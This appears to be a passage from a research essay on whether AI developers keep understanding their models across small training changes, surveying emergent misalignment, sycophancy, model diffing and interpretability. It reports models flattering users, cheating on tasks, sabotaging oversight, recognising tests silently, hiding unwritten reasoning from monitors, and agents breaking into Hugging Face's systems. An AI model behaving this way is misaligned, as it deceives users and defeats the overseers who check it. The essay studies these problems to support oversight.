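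Outsiders will find it hard to tell how well developers understand the code that AI writes for them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the data companies collect on AI use show much more about how people apply the skills they already have than about whether they are forming new ones. Similarly, the share of a laboratory's code that AI writes doesn't show how well its engineers understand that code. If AI writes 90 percent of the code, the engineers might be able to explain all of it or very little. To find out, somebody would have to pick a few recent changes and ask the people who approved them to explain the code.

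### Whether AI can restore lost understanding

The same tools can also explain code, and they might add more understanding than they remove. An AI tool can read a whole program in minutes and answer repeated questions about the same routine. If Knight Capital had had one in 2012, the tool could probably have traced the reused flag to Power Peg and found that the old code could no longer detect when an order was complete, since both facts were in the program. Before changing the tax rate, the ferry company's programmers could likewise have asked for a list of every place in the code that dealt with tax.

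AI also makes records quicker to write. In the earlier example based on Venolia's reasoning, a team spent 17 hours explaining 100 decisions and saved only five hours of searching. If an agent drafted each explanation and a person spent one minute correcting it, the team would spend less than two hours to save the same five. Some practitioners already extract decisions from their conversations with agents. A laboratory that kept these conversations could have a fuller account of its choices than most human teams have left.

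But a tool can only find reasons that somebody recorded. If the engineer who set a limit never wrote down why, an AI can suggest a likely reason from the code, but it may be wrong. One writer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that AI may "invent a confident-sounding reason", which is worse than admitting it doesn't know. A developer who has to ask doesn't know the original reason, and so may not spot the mistake.

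There is less evidence on whether AI explanations improve people's understanding. Balepur's agent summarised every set of changes it made, but its users still understood their code less well than the chatbot users did. The six students who asked it to explain the code averaged 64 percent, slightly less than those who pasted in the task's requirements, though they may have asked because they were already lost. Students whose programs had fewer comments understood them better, so more documentation doesn't automatically help. Ten of Qiao's 15 participants said that Copilot hadn't helped them understand the application, and several had used it only to produce code. Qiao and colleagues don't rule out that AI can teach people about a program. They mention tools that other researchers have designed to explain code, and earlier work in which AI helped people understand new programs.

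Shen and Tamkin's results are the most encouraging. The 12 people who used the assistant to learn about the library, whether or not it also wrote their code, averaged between 65 and 86 percent depending on how they used it. Others who used the same assistant scored below 40 percent. Similarly, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that in learning experiments generally, AI tends to improve people's immediate performance while their ability without it stays the same or falls, but the results vary a lot with how people use it.

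This may be because people learn a program by examining it routine by routine, as the undergraduate who documented Parnas's abandoned program did. An AI tool could now produce such documents in an afternoon, but the company would then have records and nobody who had worked through the code. A team that wants to understand the code has to do some of that work itself, for example by predicting what a routine does before asking the AI, or by having the AI quiz its members, as some practitioners suggest.

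For many purposes, it is enough that developers can ask an AI about the code when they need to. Storey asks only for sufficient understanding across the team, and an AI could sometimes stand in for the colleague who knows a particular part. But in Alakmeh's study, four of the five AI-steered developers who had ChatGPT completed the first task, and none of them could complete a similar one without it. A laboratory will rarely lose access to its own models, so it may care little about that, but it should care more that an engineer has to know which question to ask and has to recognise a wrong answer. An engineer who relies on a model to explain the code that trains its successor, and can't check the explanation, isn't overseeing the model.

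## Whether small changes in training have small effects

An engineer can understand every line of a change to the training pipeline and still be unable to predict what it will do to the model. The step-by-step argument assumes that a team that understands its system and one small change to it will also understand the result. This holds only if a limited change has limited effects that somebody can trace, a property called locality. Without locality, a team could stop understanding its model after one change, even if it had forgotten nothing and written down the reason for every decision.

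Programmers try to keep the effects of a change local in ordinary software by dividing the software into modules, as Linux's developers did. A programmer at the ferry company can then change the layout of a receipt without worrying about the timetable. The division sometimes fails, as when Knight Capital moved a counter in 2005 and broke a function it no longer used. But anyone who read the code could have traced the connection between the two.

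### Entanglement

Machine learning systems are much harder to divide. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to describe a problem called entanglement. If developers change one of the inputs a model learns from, training may change the weight the model gives to all the others.

Suppose a company's model estimates the price of flats from their floor area and number of rooms. Bigger flats usually have more rooms, so training splits the weight between the two. If the company stops recording rooms and retrains the model, floor area gets more weight. The estimate for a large one-room loft then goes up, even though the data on floor area has not changed.

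Sculley and his co-authors summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applied it to training settings and data selection as well as inputs. They thought it was hard to avoid, because developers turn to machine learning when they can't write down the behaviour they want as rules, and so can't easily say where one part's function ends. Even correcting an input that has always been slightly wrong can make the model's answers worse, because the model has adapted to the error.

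"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) warns about feedback loops, in which a model influences the data that it or another system later learns from. These loops make a model's behaviour difficult to predict before release, and are harder to notice when they develop gradually.

The paper reports engineers' experience and doesn't measure how large these effects are. If changing anything changed everything by only a negligible amount, the step-by-step argument would still hold. The prediction systems Google ran in 2015 were also very different from today's language models, so the slogan is best treated as a warning that still needs testing.

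### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows one small change through several releases. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that called for playful language. OpenAI also trained its models to adopt this personality, using a reward signal that favored nerdy answers. The signal gave especially high scores to metaphors about creatures, which no one intended.

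The first clear sign came after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase didn't look especially alarming at the time.

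A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and staff looked again. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others.

The system prompt explained some of this, but mentions of goblins and gremlins had also been growing from release to release, which made staff suspect that training was also a cause. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin than to answers to the same task that didn't.

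The remaining third of mentions came from outside Nerdy, where the reward had never applied. Staff measured how often the creatures appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if mentions tripled from 2 percent of answers to 6 percent with the prompt, they might triple from 0.02 to 0.06 percent without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from answers with the prompt to answers without it.

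Reusing the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning probably spread the habit further. The model then learns to imitate a habit that began with a reward, which is the kind of loop Sculley and his co-authors had warned about. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found suspicious numbers of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most references to frogs were legitimate.

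OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never came with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

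OpenAI knew why it had added the reward and had kept enough of its training data to reconstruct what happened, so poor memory and missing records don't explain this episode. OpenAI lacked predictive understanding, since nobody expected a reward for one rarely used personality to change how the model wrote for everyone else.

Staff traced the cause, as they had with the GPT-4.5 crashes, but they had an unusually easy clue because anyone can count how often a model writes "goblin". If the reward had favoured answers that were slightly too confident, they would have had no odd word to search for. OpenAI also doesn't report training a model without the reward to see whether it stopped overusing the word, so its account of how the habit spread is well supported but not proven.

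A delay in understanding an effect may matter more than the surprise of finding it. Belady and Lehman thought people need time after each release to catch up with what has changed. OpenAI began its next step before it understood an effect that had first appeared several releases earlier, so the effect carried over.

### Harmless changes that did harm together

OpenAI had a more serious surprise in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o that it had expected to be fairly subtle made ChatGPT flatter its users. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

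The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

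Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a frank answer scores 7 on the main reward signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 4 and 9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 6.6 to 5. Suppose two teams then each propose moving 15 percentage points of weight to user approval. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, by 6.3 to 5.75. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 6.5 to 6 and training starts to push the model towards flattery, a problem that neither team could have found by properly testing its own change alone.

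OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. No test measured flattery, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. The company weighed their impressions against the good test results and decided to launch based on the results.

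The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Incremental development let OpenAI undo the update before it understood what had gone wrong, because it had a recent version that it knew to be better. The testers' unease suggests that people who spend a lot of time with a model develop some predictive understanding that tests miss, though vague impressions are easy to credit in hindsight. OpenAI has since concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch, and has said that it will block launches over behaviour problems even when other measurements look good.

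### Narrow training with broad effects

Both of OpenAI's accounts describe a system in use, where many things changed at once. Researchers have also made one narrow change and measured how far its effects spread.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, and in conversations unrelated to programming it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Models trained on matched harmless examples did not behave this way. This spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others is called emergent misalignment.

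Researchers at OpenAI then found the same effect outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained models on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted something illegal or unethical. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Every set of bad advice produced misaligned answers, and subtly wrong advice produced slightly more of them than obviously wrong advice.

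Reinforcement learning could produce the effect too. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for inaccurate answers in one subject, and it became more broadly misaligned, even though the only new information it got from training was a score. This resembles the goblin case, except that the researchers chose the bad reward deliberately.

A developer is unlikely to train a model on only bad examples. In Wang's mixtures of good and bad data, mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice was wrong, or 75 percent of the code was insecure. The problem also seemed easy to reverse. After the researchers fine-tuned the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, it gave almost no misaligned answers.

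Later work makes both findings less reassuring. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them twice. The first test used only the standard questions. The second added a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as Python text, which made the questions look more like the training data.

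| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models trained on a mix with only 5 percent insecure code also gave some misaligned answers in the second test. Later fine-tuning on up to 10,000 good examples did not fully remove the problem.

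In another experiment, the bad data was a set of recipes that contained poisonous ingredients only if they involved fish. A GPT-4o model trained on a mix in which these recipes made up 20 percent of the data gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A developer who ran only the usual tests would have concluded that neither model had changed.

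Dubiński and colleagues also found that the rate on some individual questions rose and then fell as they added more insecure code. So an engineer who measured two mixes could be wrong to assume that a mix between them would have a rate between theirs.

### How solid these findings are

The rates of misaligned answers depend a lot on how researchers measure them, usually by having another AI model judge the answers. In *Position* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. Comparing rates between studies is therefore risky, though differences in scoring would not easily explain a gap as large as the one between Dubiński's two tests.

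Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd data. Of its coherent answers, 5.88 percent counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.52 percent after training on crude toilet-themed text. They argue that some of what researchers call emergent misalignment may just be unusual training weakening a model's earlier safety training. That would undercut the more dramatic interpretations but make the problem for small steps worse, because a developer can screen data for malice much more easily than for oddity.

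Other results turned out to depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to cure the model, and the cure seemed to last through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the protection disappeared. They had reproduced the basic effect, but the difference in length had led them to overestimate how durable the cure was.

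The experiments also use deliberately bad data, so they are poor guides to how often a laboratory will have such problems. Wang and colleagues tried a more realistic case, in which a model learned to cheat on real programming tasks. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. This suggests that a realistic fault in training can also affect other behavior, though perhaps less widely than deliberately bad data does.

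### Personas or distance

Wang and colleagues explain the spread with personas. During pre-training, a model learns to continue text by all sorts of characters, some of them nasty. Bad advice is more likely to come from a nasty character than from a helpful assistant, so training on it strengthens the model's internal representation of such characters, and the model picks up their other behaviour too. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters. Artificially strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models less so.

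In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of such patterns (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). The closest matches were stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. Strengthening a single pattern raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent in previously well-behaved models.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation and think the spread is predictable. A model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers. Before fine-tuning, they used these lists to measure how far 822 prompts from real conversations were from the average of the harmful training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and maliciousness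 was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When they made a model malicious by asking it to play an evil character, distance made no difference, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to a new persona.

On this account, changes in training have local effects, but "local" refers to distance inside the model, where insecure code can be close to a question about making money even though people would not think of them as related. The fish recipes fit this account well, because their effects extended to questions about the sea but no further. The persona explanation may still be partly right, since strengthening the toxic pattern does cause misalignment.

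If Li and colleagues are right, a developer could predict before training which prompts a new dataset is most likely to affect, and test those first. But distance only predicts where the damage will be worst, so the developer would first have to suspect that the data might do damage. The correlation of −0.73 is also a best-case figure, because the researchers report the layer of each model that gave the strongest correlation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise tried to predict each question's score from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning. They accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation, which is useful but leaves at least half unexplained.

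Even the format of the training data matters. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful training examples without changing their content, for instance by turning medical advice into code that returned the same advice. This cut the misalignment by 52.5 percent on average, though a reviewer would probably have considered the change cosmetic.

### What scaling laws forecast

All this might suggest that developers are guessing, but scaling laws let them forecast some results of training very well. Developers fit a formula to small training runs and use it to predict how a larger one will turn out. The most widely used version is:

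loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

The loss is the model's average error in predicting text, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model was or how much data it had. Developers estimate E, A, B, a and b from their small runs. If a is 0.3, for example, using ten times as many weights roughly halves the second term.

These forecasts are strong evidence for predictability because they hold over many orders of magnitude, but they still need care. The two most influential studies, from 2020 and 2022, reached different conclusions about how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data. Developers who followed the earlier one trained their models on too little data. Later researchers traced the difference to details such as how to count the weights and how to adjust training settings for small models.

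Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that those settings matter most. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the forecasts on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't see a scaling law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. They warn that small errors grow as forecasts extend further beyond the data.

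One of their results favours small steps, since larger models were less sensitive to their settings. At 4 million weights, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best possible loss, and at 134 million, 28.1 percent did. So at least for average error, many small changes to the settings have smaller effects as models grow. But the largest K2 model has more than a thousand times as many weights as any model in this study, so the trend may not continue to that size.

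### From average error to particular abilities

Developers can't tell from a lower average error which abilities have improved. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined earlier results on 46 tests of ability. As models improved, scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of the tests (39 percent). On the other 28, scores either fell, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

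Small differences in method could also change the pattern of scores. Two research groups trained models on the same collection of text, but on one test of common sense, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's improved steadily. The groups differed in details such as the design of the model and the number of answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho think better methods may eventually make forecasts of such scores more reliable.

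Forecasts of reinforcement learning are newer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the share of problems solved as an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as developers use more computing power. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, this work used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, and the curve lets developers predict the outcome of a long run from its early part. But the test problems came from the same source as the training problems, so a good forecast of the share solved is little evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour.

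In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested forecasts of other abilities. They trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 48,000 mathematics problems, fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing power used. The curves predicted mathematics scores and the overall average well, but predicted coding and planning scores less well.

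A developer at step 200 also couldn't have told from the fit which curve to use for a forecast, because a curve that levels off and one that keeps rising fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the model trained only on mathematics followed the rising curve more closely, while a version trained with 5,000 extra coding problems levelled off.

In the same study, Cheng and colleagues directly tested whether knowing a change is enough to know its effect by also training one of Google's Gemma models on the 48,000 mathematics problems. Qwen and Gemma both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding the coding problems to Qwen's training also reversed the effect on the share of competition programming problems that the model could solve at least once in many attempts.

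Cheng and colleagues explain this by supposing that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model tends to use. The Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question over repeated attempts before training, and 2.66 afterwards. The model also improves at other tasks that suit the strategies training has favoured, but gets worse at tasks that need the ones it has suppressed. The effect on another task therefore depends on which strategies the model tended to use beforehand, so a team can't predict it from the new data alone.

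### What developers can predict across a step

| What developers want to predict | How well they can predict it |
|---|---|
| Average error in pre-training | Closely, if they have tuned their small runs well and keep the data the same |
| Success on problems like those used in reinforcement learning | Fairly well, at least up to about twice the computing power already used |
| Score on a particular test of ability | Sometimes; 18 of 46 tests improved predictably in the results that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined |
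| Effect on tasks unlike the training data | Poorly; even the direction can differ between models |
| New habits, or changes in character | Hardly at all, unless somebody already suspects them and knows where to look |

The quantities near the top of the table are either averages over many answers or scores on what training is meant to improve. A forecast of either can be right even if the model changes in some other way. If goblins had appeared in one answer in a thousand, they would barely have changed a mathematics score or an average error.

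A team that relies on small steps therefore still needs to study the model each change produces, even when it understands the change itself. Most changes probably have modest effects, since laboratories make many and few cause visible trouble. But the size of a change to the pipeline is a poor predictor of whether it will cause trouble. Adjusting the weight of a reward signal changes only one number, yet it can affect the model more than replacing thousands of lines of data-loading code, which may not affect the model at all.

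Small steps are still worth taking. When something goes wrong, there are fewer possible causes to check, as there were for the SmolLM3 team, and there is a recent version to go back to. Both advantages shrink if a laboratory combines many changes before testing the result, or starts training the next model before explaining what the last one did.

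## Whether tests and interpretability tools can replace developers' understanding

A laboratory might hope to manage without relying on what its staff remember about a model if tools could show on demand what the model will do and how, just as people manage without memorising the phone numbers stored in their phones. Incremental development should make this easier, because the tools would only have to explain what changed from one version to the next.

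Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken it to version control, which lets programmers review the changed lines instead of rereading a whole program. They suggest that it could have caught the flattering GPT-4o update before its release.

A programmer who reviews two changed lines relies on already understanding the surrounding code. If nobody ever understood the first version of a model that way, even a perfect explanation of every later change would not explain the current version.

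Diffing can still be useful without that starting point. If a model has served a hospital well for a year, and the new version differs only in how it lays out tables, the staff can reasonably expect the new version to serve them well too. They keep their predictive understanding of the model, although they never had a mechanistic one.

### What a clean test result rules out

The simplest tool is regression testing, in which developers run a fixed set of tests on every new version and look for results that have got worse. In ordinary software, a test usually gives the same result each time, but a language model's output is partly random. It may answer the same prompt well nine times and badly the tenth, so developers have to compare how often each version answers well.

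These tests can preserve some knowledge after people leave. Once OpenAI knew that an update could make ChatGPT flatter its users, it could test every later model for flattery, even if nobody who remembered the episode still worked there. But OpenAI had no such test when the episode happened. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that fixed evaluations can detect only what somebody designed them to measure.

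Rare behaviour is a problem even when developers know what to look for. Suppose a laboratory worries that its model will occasionally tell someone to stop taking prescribed medicine. It runs 3,000 independent trials and never sees this happen. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If a problem occurs in 0.1 percent of uses, the chance that 3,000 trials will all be clean is about 5 percent. A laboratory that runs 3,000 clean trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives the approximate limit.) That limit still allows up to 1,000 cases in a million uses. Lowering it to one case in a million would take about 3 million clean trials.

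Detecting a change between versions takes even more trials. The laboratory would have to run about 23,500 trials on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a rate had doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. With that many trials, it would almost certainly miss a rise of a tenth, from 0.1 to 0.11 percent. If every release raised the rate by a tenth, the rate would more than triple in twelve releases without any two consecutive versions looking different. Comparing each new model with a much older one would help, if the laboratory had kept it.

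All these figures assume that the trials resemble real use. Suppose the model gives the bad advice in 20 percent of conversations where a user pastes in a hospital discharge letter, and never otherwise. If 1 percent of real conversations include such a letter and none of the test prompts do, the laboratory will never see the bad advice, however many trials it runs. The model will still give it 2,000 times in a million uses, twice the upper limit suggested by the 3,000 trials. Dubiński and colleagues found a gap of this kind between the standard questions and the same questions with a coding prompt.

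The trials may also be less independent than they look. A laboratory could reach 3,000 trials by running 100 prompts 30 times each. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the prompt, the laboratory has effectively tested only 100 situations, and the limit rises to about 3 percent.

A model may also respond differently because it thinks it is being tested. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, its researchers found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it thought it was being tested, but its answer didn't mention this (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, more trials of the same sort won't reveal how it behaves in real use.

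### Comparing what two versions do

Behavioural diffing addresses another weakness of regression tests, which only check behaviours that someone named in advance. Developers send many prompts to two versions of a model and sort the differences between their answers.

Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of a model on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. A program grouped similar differences, and the language model summed up each group as a claim, such as that one version gives shorter answers. The researchers dropped any group in which less than 65 percent of the differences pointed the same way. An AI judge then checked the claims on 500 new prompts, without being told which version each claim was supposed to describe.

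They scored each claim on frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge sees the behaviour at all. Accuracy is the share of those cases in which the behaviour is stronger in the version the claim names, so guessing would give 50 percent.

Researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The newer version used tables in 13.9 percent of its answers, up from 0.7 percent, and mathematical typesetting in 11.1 percent, up from 5.2 percent. The researchers confirmed both increases by counting.

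The method could also find a rarer and more serious change. The claim that a test model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice was 100 percent accurate, but it applied to only 3.4 percent of the prompts, or about 17 of 500. A developer looking at average scores could easily have missed this change.

But the method failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume that its user was a woman, because the altered model never stated this assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts. The language model instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. It also claimed that the altered model made up more facts. That claim was 72 percent accurate, so a developer who took it as a rule would often be wrong, because in more than a quarter of the cases where the judge saw invented facts, the original model made up more.

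The judge also rejected some claims when checking them against the same answers that had prompted them. Checking can remove false alarms like these, but it can't reveal what the method missed. Kempf and colleagues knew about the assumption only because somebody had planted it. They don't think such methods have been tested enough to serve as a safety audit on their own.

Choosing better prompts may help. A team at Google DeepMind has built AI agents that write their own prompts, look for differences between models and follow up anything odd. The team's paper, *building and evaluating model diffing agents*, argues that a fixed set of prompts can miss important differences, especially rare ones, and reports that even very simple agents reliably find interesting ones. OpenAI's expert testers did something similar when they felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, but an agent can try far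 more prompts than a person can.

### Comparing what happens inside them

A developer who learns that a new version uses more tables still doesn't know which internal process produces them. To find out, researchers compare the models' internal activity.

At each layer, a model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers. Researchers train another network, called a crosscoder, to rebuild two models' lists from one shared dictionary of features. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that ideally stands for one recognisable concept, and only a few features are active on any piece of text. The models share any feature that the crosscoder uses to rebuild both lists, while a feature it uses for only one model may mark a real difference between them.

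Jiralerspong and Bricken used a version that reserves part of the dictionary for each model. They compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a smaller model from DeepSeek and found a difference they hadn't known about, a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they amplified the feature, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they suppressed it, the model stopped refusing, though it usually made up the text it was asked to reproduce.

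This is a piece of mechanistic understanding, because the researchers found an internal pattern and showed that changing it changes the behaviour. But most of the features they flagged as exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screen, followed by other checks. The results also depended partly on chance. When they trained the same crosscoder three times to compare Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen, a Llama feature for claims of American superiority appeared in only two of the runs.

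The method seemed to struggle in preliminary experiments comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. This is a problem for the small-steps argument because a laboratory would make that comparison after most of its changes.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a small Gemma model before and after Google trained it to chat. A standard crosscoder flagged 3,176 features as belonging only to the chat version, but most of these were false alarms. The crosscoder's training penalised it for using features, which could push a feature's role in the original model to zero even when the feature was weakly present there. In other cases, the crosscoder used different features to describe the same concept in the original model.

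The researchers identified the false alarms by testing whether each supposedly new feature helped reconstruct the original model's activity. They then replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features, which removed most of the problem. Many of the remaining features had a clear meaning. For example, one responded to questions about the model's own feelings, and another responded to false statements by users.

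The researchers also measured how much of the change the features explained. They took the original model's activity halfway through its calculation, replaced the part the features could describe with the chat version's, and let the chat version finish. This closed 59 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions over whole answers, and 78 percent near the start of an answer. Even with the improved tool, about two fifths of the overall gap remained unexplained, in a model far smaller than those at the frontier. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a feature was a new concept or an old one that the model had begun to use differently.

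### What interpretability researchers now aim for

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) explained in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now puts more weight on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

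Recent models have also made some of the work more urgent. Developers can catch many problems by reading what a model writes as it reasons, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time.

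The team has had more success with translating internal activity into text. In the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, one copy of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into an English description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Auditors used this method to discover that Claude Opus 4.6 classified some situations as tests. In a separate trial, AI agents equipped with the tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model and could succeed even without access to its training data, which is encouraging for a laboratory that has lost its records.

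However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, or even readable. A description could contain a false statement and still help the second copy rebuild the numbers. The researchers therefore checked important findings by other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such descriptions on models in use, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

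The change of direction also affects what kind of understanding these tools offer. A translation may reveal that a model is treating a request as a trick, which helps a monitor predict trouble, but it doesn't trace how the model came to treat it that way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's team, reports a move similar to Anthropic's, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards practical problems. Neither change refutes Amodei's bet on diagnosis, since a tool can diagnose a problem without explaining everything else.

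Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the ambitious goal is much closer than this suggests. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence. They had found neurons, the single units of a network, that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, so they built tools like crosscoders to separate them.

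Cammarata now thinks most neurons can be interpreted as they are, and that some look confusing only because their functions expanded from simple ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret about 1.7 percent of neurons in an older model.

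If this is right, a laboratory could recover mechanistic understanding with far less effort than most researchers expect. But Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Knowing every neuron's job would also leave a lot unexplained. Someone could know what every employee of a bank does without knowing why the bank turned down a particular loan. Cammarata hopes that AI agents can trace on a large scale how neurons work together, which would be the more important result.

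All of these tools also require access to a working model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. The independent evaluator METR investigated but could not send prompts to the main model involved. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that OpenAI told METR its own researchers couldn't either. A laboratory that counts on recovering its understanding later therefore has to keep its old models usable.

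### Whether a tool can find the reason for a choice

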